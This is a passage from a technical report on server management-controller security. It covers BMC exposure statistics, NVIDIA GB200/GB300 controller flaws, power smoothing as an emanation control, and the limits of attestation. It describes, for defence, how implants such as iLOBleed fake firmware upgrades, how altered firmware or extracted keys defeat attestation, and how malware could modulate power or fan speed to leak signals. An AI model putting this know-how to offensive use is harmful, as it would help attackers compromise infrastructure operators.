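Lava looked only at the public internet. Moore's scans for runZero also covered devices on internal networks, and his first talk gives these figures:

| Measure | Public internet | Internal sample |
|---|---|---|
| Management devices | 125,430 | 130,448 |
| BMCs among them | 82,455 | 130,430 |
| Answer IPMI | 50,945 | 72,996 |
| Give out password-derived data | 23,288 (18.6%) | 61,817 (47.4%) |
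| Open without a credential through known flaws | 2,481 (2.0%) | 10,776 (8.3%) |
| Open without a credential once new findings are counted | 28,785 (22.9%) | 38,119 (29.2%) |

Each percentage is a share of all management devices in that column, including those that are not BMCs or do not answer IPMI. Moore's public count of devices that give out password data is close to Lava's 24,650, but the two counts are not fully independent because both drew on Shodan.

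Many of the public "devices" are honeypots, decoys that imitate real equipment to attract attackers. In a public scan of 126,151 addresses, Moore classed 27,796, or 22%, as honeypots. His scanner did not test them for flaws, but he kept them in the total. The internal sample had none. The public total in the table is slightly smaller than 126,151, and Moore does not explain the difference in his slides. If the table's total includes the same honeypots, excluding them raises the public rate from 22.9% to about 29.5%.

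On that basis, the new flaws are about equally common in the two samples. Even without the decoys, however, older, known flaws leave about 2.5% of the public devices open, against 8.3% of the internal ones. Moore attributes the lower public rates to survivor bias, presumably because owners have repaired or removed many of the weakest public devices, or attackers have disabled them. This would explain why the difference disappears for flaws that nobody had yet published. It would not explain why logins that accept an empty username were more common on the public internet, at 6.0% of devices against 2.5% of internal ones.

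Moore's two talks give somewhat different rates. In the second, at DEF CON, the public rate rises from 8% to 21% and the internal rate from 12% to 30%. That talk explicitly counts default and weak passwords, which may explain its higher starting rates. The final rates in the two talks agree to within about two percentage points, so they are more reliable than the size of the increase.

Moore says little about how he obtained the internal sample. He describes it as devices from corporate inventories in the first talk and as an "anonymized sample" in the second. runZero sells software that inventories company networks, so the data may come from its customers, but Moore does not confirm this in the slides or explain how he chose the organisations. Nor does he state there where the scanner was on each network. A scanner inside a well-guarded management network would find flaws that an ordinary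 office computer could not reach. The 29.2% is therefore the share of scanned devices that an attacker with a similar network position could enter, and it may not be typical of data centres.

### What isolation changes

An isolated cluster should have no BMCs on the public internet, so the figures for internal exposure matter more to its operator. The cluster still has an internal management network, because someone has to restart crashed nodes and install firmware. Attacks are likely to come from an insider, malware that arrived on a server, or a contractor's laptop connected to the wrong switch.

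Moore's 29.2% is a poor forecast of how many nodes in one cluster would be open. His sample mixes equipment of many makers and ages, while a cluster may have thousands of identical servers running the same firmware. If that firmware has a flaw that can be exploited without a login, nearly all the nodes are open; otherwise, almost none are. The operator can find out by testing one node of each model and firmware version. Moore's OOBscan is a single program with no dependencies, so it is fairly easy to bring into an isolated site.

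Isolation prevents someone on the internet from collecting password data from these BMCs or trying a newly published exploit against them. It also makes it hard for an intruder inside to receive instructions from outside.

Isolating a site also slows repairs. Staff have to download each BMC image elsewhere, check it, and carry it in on removable media or send it through a data diode, a link that physically allows traffic in only one direction. They have to bring in new scanner checks the same way. Known flaws may therefore remain longer at an isolated site, and staff may feel less urgency to fix them because no outsider can reach the site.

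Isolation also needs regular checks, because one misplaced cable can undo it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *CI Fortify* (2026), advice on isolating vital systems in critical infrastructure, covers testing an isolation plan, then inspecting routing tables and monitoring traffic to see whether the isolation still works. Monitoring should be easier on a management network than on most others, because BMCs have few reasons to contact anything except the gateway and a few management servers. Operators should investigate if one BMC tries to contact another.

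### Official advice and Moore's priorities

US government advice on these problems goes back to July 2013, when US-CERT's *Risks of Using the Intelligent Platform Management Interface (IPMI)* told operators to turn off anonymous logins and an IPMI option that skips authentication. Thirteen years later, Moore completed sessions using that option on 697 public devices and 1,576 internal ones.

In June 2023, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published joint guidance on hardening BMCs. CISA (2023) noted that operators often overlook strong credentials, firmware updates and network segmentation. The State of Oregon's *CISA and NSA Help Organizations Secure Baseboard Management Controllers* summarizes further steps, such as checking separately for BMC updates, monitoring the firmware for unexpected changes, and moving sensitive work to hardware that can audit BMC firmware. The guidance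 also recommends patching and restricting unused BMCs, because someone may activate them later. This applies even to an operator who manages servers through host software and leaves the BMC's port unplugged, because the BMC's links inside the chassis remain.

CISA's directives, unlike this guidance, bind US federal civilian agencies. Under *BOD 23-02*, also from June 2023, an agency that learns of an exposed management interface has 14 days to take it off the internet or put it behind controls that check all access. CISA recommends an isolated management network.

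On 10 June 2026, CISA (2026) issued BOD 26-04, which sets deadlines for repairing flaws. It replaces two earlier directives on patching, but not BOD 23-02. The deadlines depend on whether outsiders can reach the device, whether attackers are known to have exploited the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and whether it gives them total or only partial control. According to Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026), a known exploited flaw that gives total control has a deadline of three days, even on a device that outsiders cannot reach. The agency must also check whether an attacker has already compromised the device. A flaw that meets none of the four criteria can wait until the next scheduled upgrade.

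The exploited MegaRAC flaw would fall under the three-day rule because it is in CISA's catalogue and CISA assesses that it gives an attacker total control. Agencies have to meet the new deadlines by 7 December 2026. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), calls the deadlines "bordering on unrealistic" and notes that the directive does not address flaws without a patch. Such flaws are common in BMCs, as the slow MegaRAC repairs showed.

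According to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, taking a device off the internet can extend the deadline for repairing flaws with no known exploitation. This is sensible for an agency with thousands of flaws to repair and limited staff. It suits emanation controls less well, because they are meant to contain malware that is already inside. An isolated site that voluntarily adopts CISA's model should probably treat its BMCs as exposed to their own hosts and use the shorter deadlines.

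Moore ranks securing the BMC's own settings above separating its network. He puts turning off IPMI first, closing the host interface second, and giving every device a unique username and a unique password third. He puts separate VLANs and dedicated management ports last.

A unique username helps because some BMCs give out password data only for accounts that exist, so the attacker has to guess the name first. Turning off IPMI removes the password leak, but an operator whose provisioning software still uses IPMI has to switch that software to Redfish first.

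For an emanation control, closing the host interface should come first, because the other measures mainly restrict people and machines on the network.

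## NVIDIA GB200 and GB300 racks: two layers of management controller

NVIDIA's GB200 and GB300 racks, which companies use to train and run large AI models, have two layers of management controller in every compute tray. The BMC connects to the management network, and behind it the HGX management controller (HMC) manages the GPUs. According to NVIDIA's documentation, a BMC login is enough to change many of the GPU settings, so the second layer doesn't protect those settings from someone who has taken over the BMC.

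### The controllers in a rack

The DGX GB200, the complete rack that NVIDIA sells under its own name, has 18 compute trays, each with four GPUs and two CPUs, and nine switch trays that connect the 72 GPUs (NVIDIA, 2025). Each compute tray has a BMC, an HMC and two BlueField-3 network cards, each with its own processor and BMC. Each switch tray also has a BMC. The rack therefore has 81 management controllers, not counting any in the eight power shelves, which supply the trays with direct current at about 50 volts.

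One management network reaches the compute trays, switch trays and power shelves. The cluster's head node, a server that runs NVIDIA's management software, has access to all of them, so an intruder there would be in much the same position as someone who controls OpenStack's Ironic.

The HMC has no port of its own on this network, so its commands go through the BMC. On other companies' servers, the two controllers can come from different suppliers. NVIDIA provides the HGX board with the GPUs and the HMC, and the server maker adds its own BMC.

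Liquid cools the processors and GPUs in these racks, and the tray's fans cool only the remaining parts, such as network cards and drives. Malware that heats a GPU should therefore affect the tray's fans less than it would in an air-cooled server, although it could still work the drives or network cards harder. The power supplies are also air-cooled. If their fans speed up with load, as is common, a GPU workload could change the rack's noise in a way that the tray's BMC does not control.

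NVIDIA's GB200 guide lists no BMC or HMC commands for setting a fan or pump speed. The pumps are part of the wider cooling system. The manual for NVIDIA's Mission Control software covers readings from cooling distribution units and rules for responding to leaks.

### Which controller can change what

NVIDIA's *Redfish API* describes how NVIDIA's power-management software logs in to a BMC and sets power limits. On GB200 and GB300 systems, the software can set a limit for each GPU, each processor, and a module that combines them. Each limit has a permitted range. In the example for a B200 GPU, the range is 200 to 1,000 watts and the default is 700.

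Administrators can also choose a power profile, a group of settings that NVIDIA has tuned for a type of work. According to NVIDIA's *Power and Thermals*, a profile can set the GPU's power limit, processor clock and memory clock. Administrators can select one through Redfish on the HMC or with tools on the host.

| Controller | Number in a rack | Relevant settings that NVIDIA documents | Effect of a reset |
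|---|---|---|---|
| Compute-tray BMC | 18 | Passes GPU, processor and module power limits and power profiles to the HMC | A factory reset erases the BMC's configuration |
| HMC | 18 | Applies those limits and profiles; power smoothing | A factory reset erases custom settings; the effect of a restart is unclear |
| BlueField-3 BMC | 36 | Power cap for the card | A new cap takes effect only after the card reboots |
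| Switch-tray BMC | 9 | Attestation and recovery | Unclear |

NVIDIA does not state in its Redfish documentation whether a GPU power limit survives a restart or a power cycle, so an operator who uses such a limit to control emanations should set it again after every reset and read it back. A factory reset of the BMC also restores NVIDIA's published default login, which works until someone changes it.

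The BlueField cap is little use for signalling because NVIDIA requires a reboot of the card for each change. A GPU limit, like the processor limits on AMD servers, is a better candidate, but nobody has published measurements of how quickly the GPU's power draw follows a new limit.

Some features of these racks make it harder to keep a setting fixed, even without an intruder. Mission Control lets developers choose a power profile for their own jobs. NVIDIA also describes "power sloshing", in which GPUs use power that other components in the rack or module are not using, so the power available to one GPU depends on how much the others use. An operator who wants steady emissions would have to turn off both features, or at least find out how much variation they allow.

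On the GB300, the switch chips also have power profiles. Administrators can read each chip's power use as an average over 50 milliseconds or one second. These averages could reveal a slow signal but would hide one in the kilohertz range.

### Power smoothing as a possible control

Power smoothing, which NVIDIA developed to steady the load on the grid, is the closest thing in these racks to an emanation control for the workload channel. NVIDIA's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI* describes three parts. A power cap rises gradually when a job starts. Capacitors in the power shelves absorb short swings while it runs. When the GPU's average power falls to idle levels, a "burner" keeps power draw up, then lowers it slowly if work does not resume.

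The capacitors hold 65 joules for each GPU, enough to supply 500 watts for 0.13 seconds. A 500-watt swing that lasted longer could still show on the mains cable. In NVIDIA's test, the new power supplies cut the peak demand of an ordinary training job by 30% and removed most of the fast variation on the mains side. NVIDIA did not test whether a deliberate signal could get through.

The capacitors also do not reduce the power swings inside the rack, which NVIDIA designed the trays and internal power lines to tolerate. A magnetic sensor close to a GPU, like the one Xiao and colleagues used, should therefore still pick up a signal that the capacitors keep from reaching the mains.

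The burner starts when power falls to idle levels, so malware that switches between a heavy and a moderate load might never trigger it. The GB200 hardware also has a programmable minimum power level, or floor, which could help more. If a GPU had a cap of 1,000 watts and a floor of 900, malware could vary the power draw by at most 100 watts to send a signal. Maintaining that floor would use an expensive amount of electricity whenever the GPU had little to do, and an operator would first have to check that the hardware accepts a floor that high.

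Software running as root on the host can change the power-smoothing settings. NVIDIA's *Power Smoothing Information* documents a function that activates a smoothing profile and requires root or administrator permissions. Other functions let host software edit a profile or switch smoothing on and off, and the related values include an administrator override. An operator would need to test whether root on the host can undo an override set through the HMC. If it can, the malware that the control is meant to contain can turn the control off.

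### The boundary between the BMC and the HMC

In September 2025, NVIDIA disclosed CVE-2025-23337, a flaw in the HMC of GB200, GB300 and B300 systems. Someone with administrator access to the BMC could use it to become an administrator on the HMC. According to GCVE (2025), this could let the attacker run code, read or alter data, or disable the controller. NVIDIA classified the flaw as exposing internal parts through debugging access, but has not published how the attack works. CISA recorded no exploitation. It judged that attackers could not automate the attack, but that a successful one would give them total control of the target.

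The affected releases were version 1.2 for the GB200, a development release numbered 0.8 for the GB300, and version 0.6 for the B300. Version 1.3 fixed the problem on the GB200. For the other two, the fixed releases appear to have nearly the same numbers as the affected ones, so owners of early systems may have to ask NVIDIA which build they have. Most GB300 owners should be safe, because NVIDIA (2025) dates the first full release of that system's software, 1.0.0, to October 2025, after the disclosure.

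Six months earlier, NVIDIA had disclosed almost the same flaw, CVE-2024-0114, in the HMC on boards with eight GPUs of the older Hopper generation. GCVE (2025) describes the two flaws in the same words apart from the product names. The UAE Cyber Security Council lists firmware versions 1.3.0 to 1.5.0 as affected and 1.6.0 as fixed. Its alert also covers a flaw in the GPU firmware that could let a customer with access to a GPU make an unsupported write and cause a denial of service.

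OpenCVE's *CVE-2024-0114* (2025) lists the Hopper HMC flaw at 8.1 out of 10 (high severity), while the newer HMC flaw, CVE-2025-23337, scores 6.7 (medium). The newer flaw scores lower even though NVIDIA rated its effect on confidentiality as worse and its other effects as equal. The lower score comes from scope, an input that records whether an attack on one component harms another that has its own security controls. NVIDIA recorded a change of scope only for the Hopper flaw. With a change of scope, CVE-2025-23337 would score 8.2.

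The older rating seems more accurate if the HMC is supposed to be a separate line of defence. An attacker who uses control of a server maker's BMC to take over NVIDIA's HMC has crossed into a second controller, which often runs a different company's firmware.

Compromising the BMC should not give an attacker control of the GPU settings, and repairing these flaws only partly prevents that. A BMC administrator can still change GPU power limits and profiles with ordinary Redfish requests, and can also restart the HMC, return it to factory settings and clear its event log. To prevent this, the HMC would have to require a separate login for such requests, with credentials that are never stored on the BMC or sent through it.

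The repair prevents an intruder on the BMC from using the flaw to run code on the HMC. An intact HMC should report a changed power limit accurately, though its report still passes through the BMC. An altered HMC could give false readings, as altered BMC firmware can, and might keep doing so after the operator had cleaned the BMC. Nobody has demonstrated this on an NVIDIA rack, or combined an HMC compromise with an emanation channel.

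Installing older firmware could restore the flaw. NVIDIA's *Redfish APIs Support*, which covers the DGX B300, describes a forced update that overrides the check for newer firmware. The system's root of trust may have its own rollback protection, but an operator should confirm on a test machine that it refuses a release from before the fix. The GB200 also has a hardware write-protection setting, which NVIDIA recommends turning on after updates. A BMC administrator can turn it off, so it mainly prevents accidents and attacks by people with fewer privileges.

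NVIDIA does not appear to have disclosed another flaw in the BMC–HMC boundary in 2026. The nearest is CVE-2025-33242, which concerns a microcontroller for the ConnectX-8 network hardware in B300 systems. Cybersecurity Help's *Hardware Internal or Debug Modes Allow Override of Locks* (2026) rates it as low severity and lists a patch. As the title suggests, debugging features undermined a lock, which is the same general weakness as in the two HMC flaws.

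### What outside researchers and GPU operators have found

The BlueField cards give an attacker other controllers to attack. In September 2025, NVIDIA fixed CVE-2025-23256, a vulnerability that could let someone with local access to a BlueField management interface bypass its authentication and change the system configuration. heise's *Nvidia security vulnerabilities* called it the most dangerous of that month's batch and reported no attacks.

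Moore includes the BlueField-3 among the seven product groups in his table of highlighted results from August 2026, and lists OpenBMC's IPMI service as a separate entry. Neither of the GB200's tray controllers appears in the table. NVIDIA builds on OpenBMC, so these controllers could have some of the same errors, but nobody has published a test.

In the meantime, operators can reduce the risk by disabling IPMI if remote management does not require it, as both NVIDIA and Moore recommend. However, NVIDIA's own instructions for restarting a GB200 rack use IPMI commands as their example.

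At least one large GPU operator, CoreWeave, tests this layer with its own red team, a group that attacks the company's equipment to find weaknesses. In June 2026, Supermicro credited the team and CoreWeave's Hoang Bui with finding CVE-2026-3820, the command-injection flaw in its BMC's email settings. Supermicro scored the flaw 7.2 and warned that it could permanently compromise the controller.

Supermicro knew of no malicious use, and neither did CISA, according to its assessment in GCVE. The GCVE record names a complete server, the AS-2115HS-TNR, but Supermicro's bulletin lists motherboards, so an owner who knows only the server's model number has to find out which board is inside. Supermicro does not state which machine CoreWeave was testing, so the finding is not evidence about NVIDIA's HMC or about GB200 racks in particular.

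Moore's list of false leads includes a similar weakness, an injection through email settings that a filter made harmless, in a product he does not name. One filter can determine whether firmware has this flaw, so testing one manufacturer's controller reveals little about another's. CoreWeave's customers benefit from its test, but someone who rents a GPU usually has neither the BMC login nor the permission to repeat it.

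### What NVIDIA's attestation covers

NVIDIA publishes reference values for much of the firmware in these racks, and its GB300 release has a separate file of them for each of several firmware bundles. The HMC bundle includes the HMC firmware, the GPU firmware and the host's startup code. Other files are for the tray BMC's firmware, the ConnectX-8 network hardware, and the switch tray's operating system, BMC and startup code. The switch tray's programmable logic chips have their own firmware bundle, but NVIDIA lists no reference value file for it.

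Separate root-of-trust chips in the switch tray check the BMC, the startup firmware, the switch chips and an FPGA (a chip with reprogrammable circuits). NVIDIA says each root of trust measures its own firmware as well as the component it protects. NVIDIA's *DPU BMC SPDM Attestation via Redfish* describes two roots of trust on a BlueField card, one for the card's processors and network functions and one for its BMC. On the GB200 compute tray, the BMC and the HMC have separate roots of trust, so altering one controller's firmware should not let an attacker sign false measurements for the other.

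Some measurements cover configuration as well as code. According to NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, attestation is meant to assure that a device has the expected firmware and has not been misconfigured. For the ConnectX-8, NVIDIA lists the firmware version, a hash of the firmware and a hash of the server maker's platform configuration.

These measurements appear to leave out the settings that matter for an emanation control. NVIDIA's published descriptions of them do not mention a GPU power limit, clock limit, smoothing profile or fan speed. For its network cards, NVIDIA's reference file includes only measurements that affect the device's security, and a power limit would normally count as a performance setting. NVIDIA also could not publish one correct value for a limit that operators change from job to job.

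GPU attestation may also not cover the whole driver. In April 2025, NVIDIA's public service for reference values had entries for GPU drivers, GPU startup firmware, network cards and switch startup firmware, according to the IETF's *NVIDIA Endorsement Distribution API*. But a user reported on NVIDIA's developer forum that verification still passed after they loaded a modified driver kernel module on the host (*What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*).

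This is one user's report, and the measurement may be meant to cover only the parts of the driver that run on the GPU. The report matters because NVIDIA describes the power-smoothing algorithm as part of a software driver. If the algorithm runs on the host, malware with root access could replace it with a version that never starts the burner, and the GPU could still pass attestation.

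## Remote attestation: what a signed measurement proves about a setting

In December 2021, the Iranian security company Amnpardaz described an implant it had found in HPE's iLO 4 controllers and named iLOBleed. The implant blocked firmware upgrades but made them appear to work. Amnpardaz's report, quoted in SecurityWeek's *Sophisticated iLOBleed Rootkit Targets HP Servers*, describes "all the right messages and logs" and a new version number in the web console.

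The attackers disguised the implant as a module of the iLO firmware, so it survived when administrators reinstalled the host's operating system. According to The Record's *Threat actor uses HP iLO rootkit to wipe servers*, Amnpardaz had investigated several such incidents since 2020 and found that the attackers had set the implant to wipe a server's disks repeatedly. HPE had redesigned iLO's web pages, but an infected controller showed the old design with a recent version number. Amnpardaz warned that the attackers could correct this one visible mistake.

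In a thread on HPE's forum, *More information on iLOBleed Rootkit* (2022), a customer was told by HPE that it had patched the underlying flaw in 2017. Someone who said they worked for Amnpardaz replied that the latest patches did not make a server safe. An implant that arrived before the patch could fake its installation. If the patch came first, an attacker could install an older release, infect the controller and then appear to upgrade it again. HPE's newer iLO 5 could refuse older releases, but only if the owner turned that option on. The same person wrote that there was no way at the time to verify a server's firmware. Amnpardaz released an open-source scanner later that month.

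A BMC's firmware reports its own version number, so if an attacker has altered the firmware, an operator cannot trust that number or any fan speed or power limit the BMC reports. Remote attestation bases the report on a part of the device that the firmware cannot alter.

### From startup to signature

Attestation begins when the BMC starts. The root of trust may be code fixed inside the BMC chip or a separate chip on the board. It measures the first program in flash by calculating its hash before the program runs. The first program then measures the second before starting it, and the chain can continue through the kernel and the ordinary files. Because of this order, altered code cannot prevent the device from recording that code's hash.

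Many devices combine the hashes in a register that software can add to but not overwrite. When a stage measures some data d, the register's value changes from M to

M′ = H(M ‖ d),

where H is a hash function and ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end. The register starts at zero. Code that runs later can add entries, but to restore an earlier value it would have to find data that produces a chosen hash, which is not practical. The Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that usually serves the host, keeps its measurements this way. DMTF's *SPDM Specification* lets other devices do the same.

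SPDM, the Security Protocol and Data Model, is a protocol for requesting measurements from components such as network cards, GPUs and BMCs. DMTF, the industry association that also publishes Redfish, maintains it. A typical exchange has four steps:

1. The verifier collects the device's certificates, which link its signing key to the manufacturer.
2. The verifier requests the measurements and sends a 32-byte random number.
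3. The device returns the measurements with a signature over the exchange, including the random number.
4. The verifier checks the signature and compares the measurements with its reference values.

The random number prevents an intruder from replaying a good answer recorded before the attack. But SPDM does not require a signature on every answer, and some devices cannot sign at all. To save time, a verifier can make several requests and ask for one signature at the end that covers them all. DMTF recommends that the verifier not use any of the measurements until it has checked that signature.

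A new signature can also cover an old measurement. Some devices can measure themselves again on request, while others return the values from their last startup. If a verifier needs fresh values from the second kind, the specification requires a reset. An operator who attests such a device every hour could keep receiving new signatures on a measurement from last month.

A server's BMC often relays the verifier's requests to other components. A compromised BMC cannot alter a signed answer without the verifier noticing, but it can withhold the answer or forward the request to a healthy device in another server. The verifier therefore has to treat a missing answer as a failure and know which signing key belongs to which server.

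### The standards in late 2026

DMTF released version 1.4.0 of its *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* in May 2025. The specification's version history shows only corrections to versions 1.2 and 1.3 after that, in December 2025. In August 2026, CHIPS Alliance (2026), an industry group that develops open-source chip designs, still described version 1.5 as forthcoming. ISO/IEC also made SPDM an international standard in 2026, with *Information technology — Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection* (2026).

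Products can be several versions behind the SPDM standard. NVIDIA (2025) documents SPDM 1.1, which dates from 2020, for collecting measurements from its network devices. This matters for settings that change while a device is running, because SPDM 1.4 lets a device send a message when one of its measurements changes, but NVIDIA's list of supported commands includes none for subscribing to such messages.

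Caliptra is an open-source root of trust that chipmakers can build into their products. Version 2.1 of the hardware design came out in October 2025, according to *How Open-Source Frameworks Are Quietly Displacing Proprietary Security IP Blocks* (Menting, 2025). Engineers from Microsoft and NXP were due to present parts of version 2.2 in October 2026. Caliptra began with processors, GPUs, network cards and drives, and CHIPS Alliance's specification, *Caliptra*, now also covers BMCs and power supplies. Caliptra supplies measurements and signatures, and SPDM can carry them to the verifier.

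A TPM 2.0 can sign a selection of its registers together with the verifier's random number. By convention, the host's startup firmware records its own code in one register and the platform's configuration in another. A server maker could therefore include a BIOS limit on processor frequency or power in the configuration register, but it does not have to include every BIOS setting. The BMC's fan table is in a different flash chip, which the host's startup firmware does not normally measure.

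The US standards agency NIST takes a broader view in Regenscheid's *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (SP 800-193, 2018), which still appears to be the current edition. Its three principles are protection, detection and recovery. As the Caliptra specification summarizes them, a device should authenticate changes to its firmware and critical data, detect corruption in either, and be able to restore both. A fan table would get this treatment only if the manufacturer classed it as critical data. Even then, the device could accept an intruder's change as authorized if the intruder had an administrator's login.

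### What a device may include in its measurements

Besides firmware hashes, SPDM defines a measurement type for firmware configuration and another for hardware configuration, such as straps (pins whose wiring selects an option). A device can report either the hash of a setting or the setting itself. A BMC could therefore send a signed copy of its fan table without any change to the standard.

But DMTF does not require a device to report any particular setting. Apart from a few reserved positions, manufacturers decide what goes in each numbered measurement, so the same number can refer to a firmware hash on one device and a configuration hash on another. A device can supply a list explaining its measurements, in a format defined by the manufacturer or another body. SPDM also has an "informational" type for data that carries no sensitive security attributes. A manufacturer that regarded fan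 speed as a comfort or efficiency setting might report it as informational, and a verifier might then ignore it.

The attestation specification from the Open Compute Project, which develops shared hardware designs for data centres, has requirements for "security-relevant configuration data". These apply to a fan table only if someone decides that it is relevant to security.

NVIDIA's *ConnectX-8 Measurements* shows that some devices already measure configuration, but BMC attestation is usually less detailed. According to a conference abstract that CHIPS Alliance published, BMC firmware ships as one signed image, and attestation can be matched with the build records only for the whole image. A measurement of that image would normally leave out the separate area where BMCs keep their settings. An operator who wants the report to include a fan table or power limit would have to ask the BMC's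 maker for a list of measured items.

The operator chooses the setting, so the reference value would have to come from the operator. If the BMC reports the table itself instead of a hash, the operator can check directly that every entry is 6,000 revolutions per minute, and can update that check when the operator changes the speed.

### A fan table under four claims

A successful attestation can support several claims about a setting, and they are easy to confuse. The table applies them to a server whose fans should run at 6,000 revolutions per minute at every temperature.

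| Claim | Evidence | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The BMC loaded approved code | A signed hash of the firmware | The fan table could contain any speed |
| The BMC loaded the approved configuration | A signed hash or copy of the table from startup | Someone could have changed the table since |
| The value now in use is the approved one | A current reading from the fan program or fan controller | Altered code could give a false reading |
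| The hardware is obeying that value | A measurement of the fan itself | The instrument could miss a small or brief change |

Attestation is best at showing whether a controller is running approved code. It would probably have exposed iLOBleed, because the extra module would have changed the firmware's hash. It can also catch altered firmware that got past a faulty signature check, because the verifier compares the hash with a known value and does not rely on the updater's decision.

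However, the measurements have to cover the kernel. If they covered only the bootloaders, as the startup check on Supermicro's X13SEM-F did, they would still match the reference values when an altered kernel was controlling the fans.

Engineers from Microsoft and KonaSense have proposed measuring each software package in a BMC image separately. Their method combines the package hashes into a single value, which the device records in a TPM register so that it can later prove that a given package was included. An operator could then confirm that a BMC had started with a particular release of the fan-control program. If an administrator could change the program's table, the table would still need its own measurement.

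The BMC's settings area holds the fan table along with network addresses, user accounts and other data that differ from server to server. A hash of the whole area would be different on almost every server and would change whenever an administrator changed a password. A hash of the fan table alone would be the same on every server with the same table, so an operator could check all of them against one approved reference value.

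An intruder can add a program through an altered configuration file, as Moore did. Measuring the table alone would miss that program, and the hashes of the firmware and the table would both match while it varied the fan speed. If the BMC can run programs from the settings area, it has to measure them before running them.

A measurement from startup records the table as it was then, which may not be the table now in use. If an intruder later edits the table and restarts only the fan program, the BMC keeps running, so its startup measurements still match.

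Accelerators have the same problem. *Empowering Data Centers for Next Generation Trusted Computing* (Dhar, Sridhara and colleagues, 2022) points out that a hostile operating system or hypervisor can reconfigure a device, or replace its firmware, after the device has started correctly. The paper's example of such a setting is how NVIDIA's A100 divides one GPU among several customers. The proposed design attests each device's initial state and then prevents changes, with a trusted controller between the network and any device that cannot protect itself. The threat model excludes side channels, so the paper does not consider fan speed or power draw as a way to leak data.

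The same approach could work for an emanation control. The BMC's first trusted program would load the fan table into a fan controller, lock the controller until the next power cycle, and record both the table and the lock. If the hardware enforced the lock, the startup measurement would still describe the setting in use hours later. The CHIPS Alliance specification states the underlying principle that a root of trust "must be in control of the configuration" to measure and attest it. Caliptra's own example is whether someone has enabled debugging, rather than a fan setting.

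Even a correct value does not show what the hardware is doing, as PMFault demonstrated for voltage. If altered firmware varied the pulses it sent to the fans, a signed measurement of the table would not show this, because the table would still be correct.

### Changes after startup and flaws in approved code

If an attacker runs code only in the BMC's memory, as NVIDIA's security team did against MegaRAC, the startup measurements still match because the BMC started with approved code. They would also match if an intruder got in through MegaRAC's login flaw and changed a setting with an ordinary command.

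The reference values therefore have to exclude releases with known flaws, even genuine ones. The hash of a vulnerable release will match until the operator removes it from the approved list. SPDM can report a security version number, which lets a verifier reject any release below a chosen minimum. As with a rollback counter, this works only if the manufacturer raises the number when it fixes a flaw.

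When a device has installed an update but is not yet running it, SPDM lets the verifier request either the current measurements or the ones that will apply after the update takes effect. A verifier that requests the new values by mistake could approve a BMC that is still running the old firmware.

Defenders usually respond to the risk of changes after startup by measuring again while the device is running. Under SPDM, a device may be able to calculate fresh measurements on request. It can also flag that a value changed during a series of requests and, in recent versions, notify the verifier of a change. For a fan table, a notification would be better than an hourly check, because an intruder could not avoid it by restoring the table between checks.

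If the BMC's main firmware does the repeated measuring, an intruder with full control of that firmware could supply the old table for hashing while the fans use a new one. A separate processor inside the chip could read the BMC's memory directly, but it would need the location of the fan program's working values. Those values also change as the program runs, which makes them harder to check than program code, which should stay the same.

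Restarting the BMC is a simpler way to get fresh measurements. It removes code that exists only in memory and makes the root of trust measure everything in the startup chain again. The host can usually keep running, but the fans may change speed while their controller is unavailable. The restart does not remove a program that the BMC loads from its settings area, and an intruder who still has a password or a working exploit can return afterwards.

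SPDM is also useful after an attack because it can report a device's record of whether someone has used an intrusive debugging mode, either since the last reset or at any time since the device left the factory. NVIDIA has not published whether an attack through the debugging flaws in its HGX management controllers would appear in that record.

### Extracted attestation keys

All of this depends on the device's signing key staying secret. Someone who copies the key can sign any measurements, including the hash of approved firmware and a table full of 6,000s, without the device using either, and the verifier cannot detect this from the signature.

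Root-of-trust designers put much of their effort into preventing this. According to the CHIPS Alliance specification, Caliptra derives its keys from a secret unique to each chip and keeps them in a store that software cannot read. In the threat model for the most valuable secrets, an attacker already controls all the changeable code on the chip. Such an attacker might be able to misuse a key while in control, but should not be able to copy it.

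Caliptra's threat model also covers attackers who disturb the chip's clock or voltage to cause errors, and those who try to infer a key from its power draw, electromagnetic emissions or sound. The designers treat this leakage as a threat to the root of trust itself, and strongly recommend countermeasures against fault injection and against power and electromagnetic analysis. The threat model excludes attacks that open the chip's package.

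In October 2025, TEE.fail, by researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix, showed that attackers could extract attestation keys with equipment costing less than $1,000. The researchers attached a device to the wires between a server's processor and its DDR5 memory. From the encrypted traffic, they recovered keys that Intel processors use to attest protected software. They could then produce valid reports for unprotected software. They also used forged reports to undermine NVIDIA's confidential computing on GPUs, which depends on the processor's attestation as well as the GPU's.

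TEE.fail requires physical access to the server, which malware does not have but an insider or the hosting company might. The method should not work directly on a BMC root of trust that keeps its key inside the chip, because the key never crosses the memory bus. It shows that a customer who attests a rented server is still trusting anyone who can open the case.

If the verifier accepts any genuine device from a manufacturer, an attacker with one stolen key can sign measurements for many servers. Checking for a particular key from each server limits the damage to the server whose key was stolen. This is one reason DMTF strongly recommends a unique identity key for every device.

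SPDM also allows a device to derive its signing key partly from a measurement of its firmware, so that new firmware gets a new key. A key stolen through a flaw in one release would then not match the certificate for the next. An attacker could still present the old certificate, so the verifier has to stop accepting it. Dhar and colleagues assume that verifiers have an up-to-date list of revoked devices, which an isolated site would have to bring in by hand.

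Caliptra's developers are also working on a way for a chip to create a new identity from secrets that never leave it. Two Microsoft engineers were due to present the method at the October 2026 conference. It would help after a suspected leak of a signing key, but not if an attacker had extracted the secrets from which the chip derives its keys.

### Evidence that does not pass through the BMC

A separate chip, such as ASPEED's AST1060, can check the BMC's flash without relying on the BMC. The AST1060 is the root-of-trust chip that can also filter bus commands. In a typical design, the chip verifies the flash before it lets the BMC start, then monitors the connection between them and blocks writes to protected regions. An implant such as iLOBleed, which depends on altered firmware in flash, would have to defeat the chip as well as the BMC's updater.

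This approach has some of the same limits as startup measurements. The chip cannot check code that exists only in the BMC's memory, and it has to allow writes to the settings area so that administrators can change settings. The CHIPS Alliance specification warns that a person with access to the board could insert a device between the chip and the flash. The chip's firmware can also have flaws, as NCC Group found in Tektagon.

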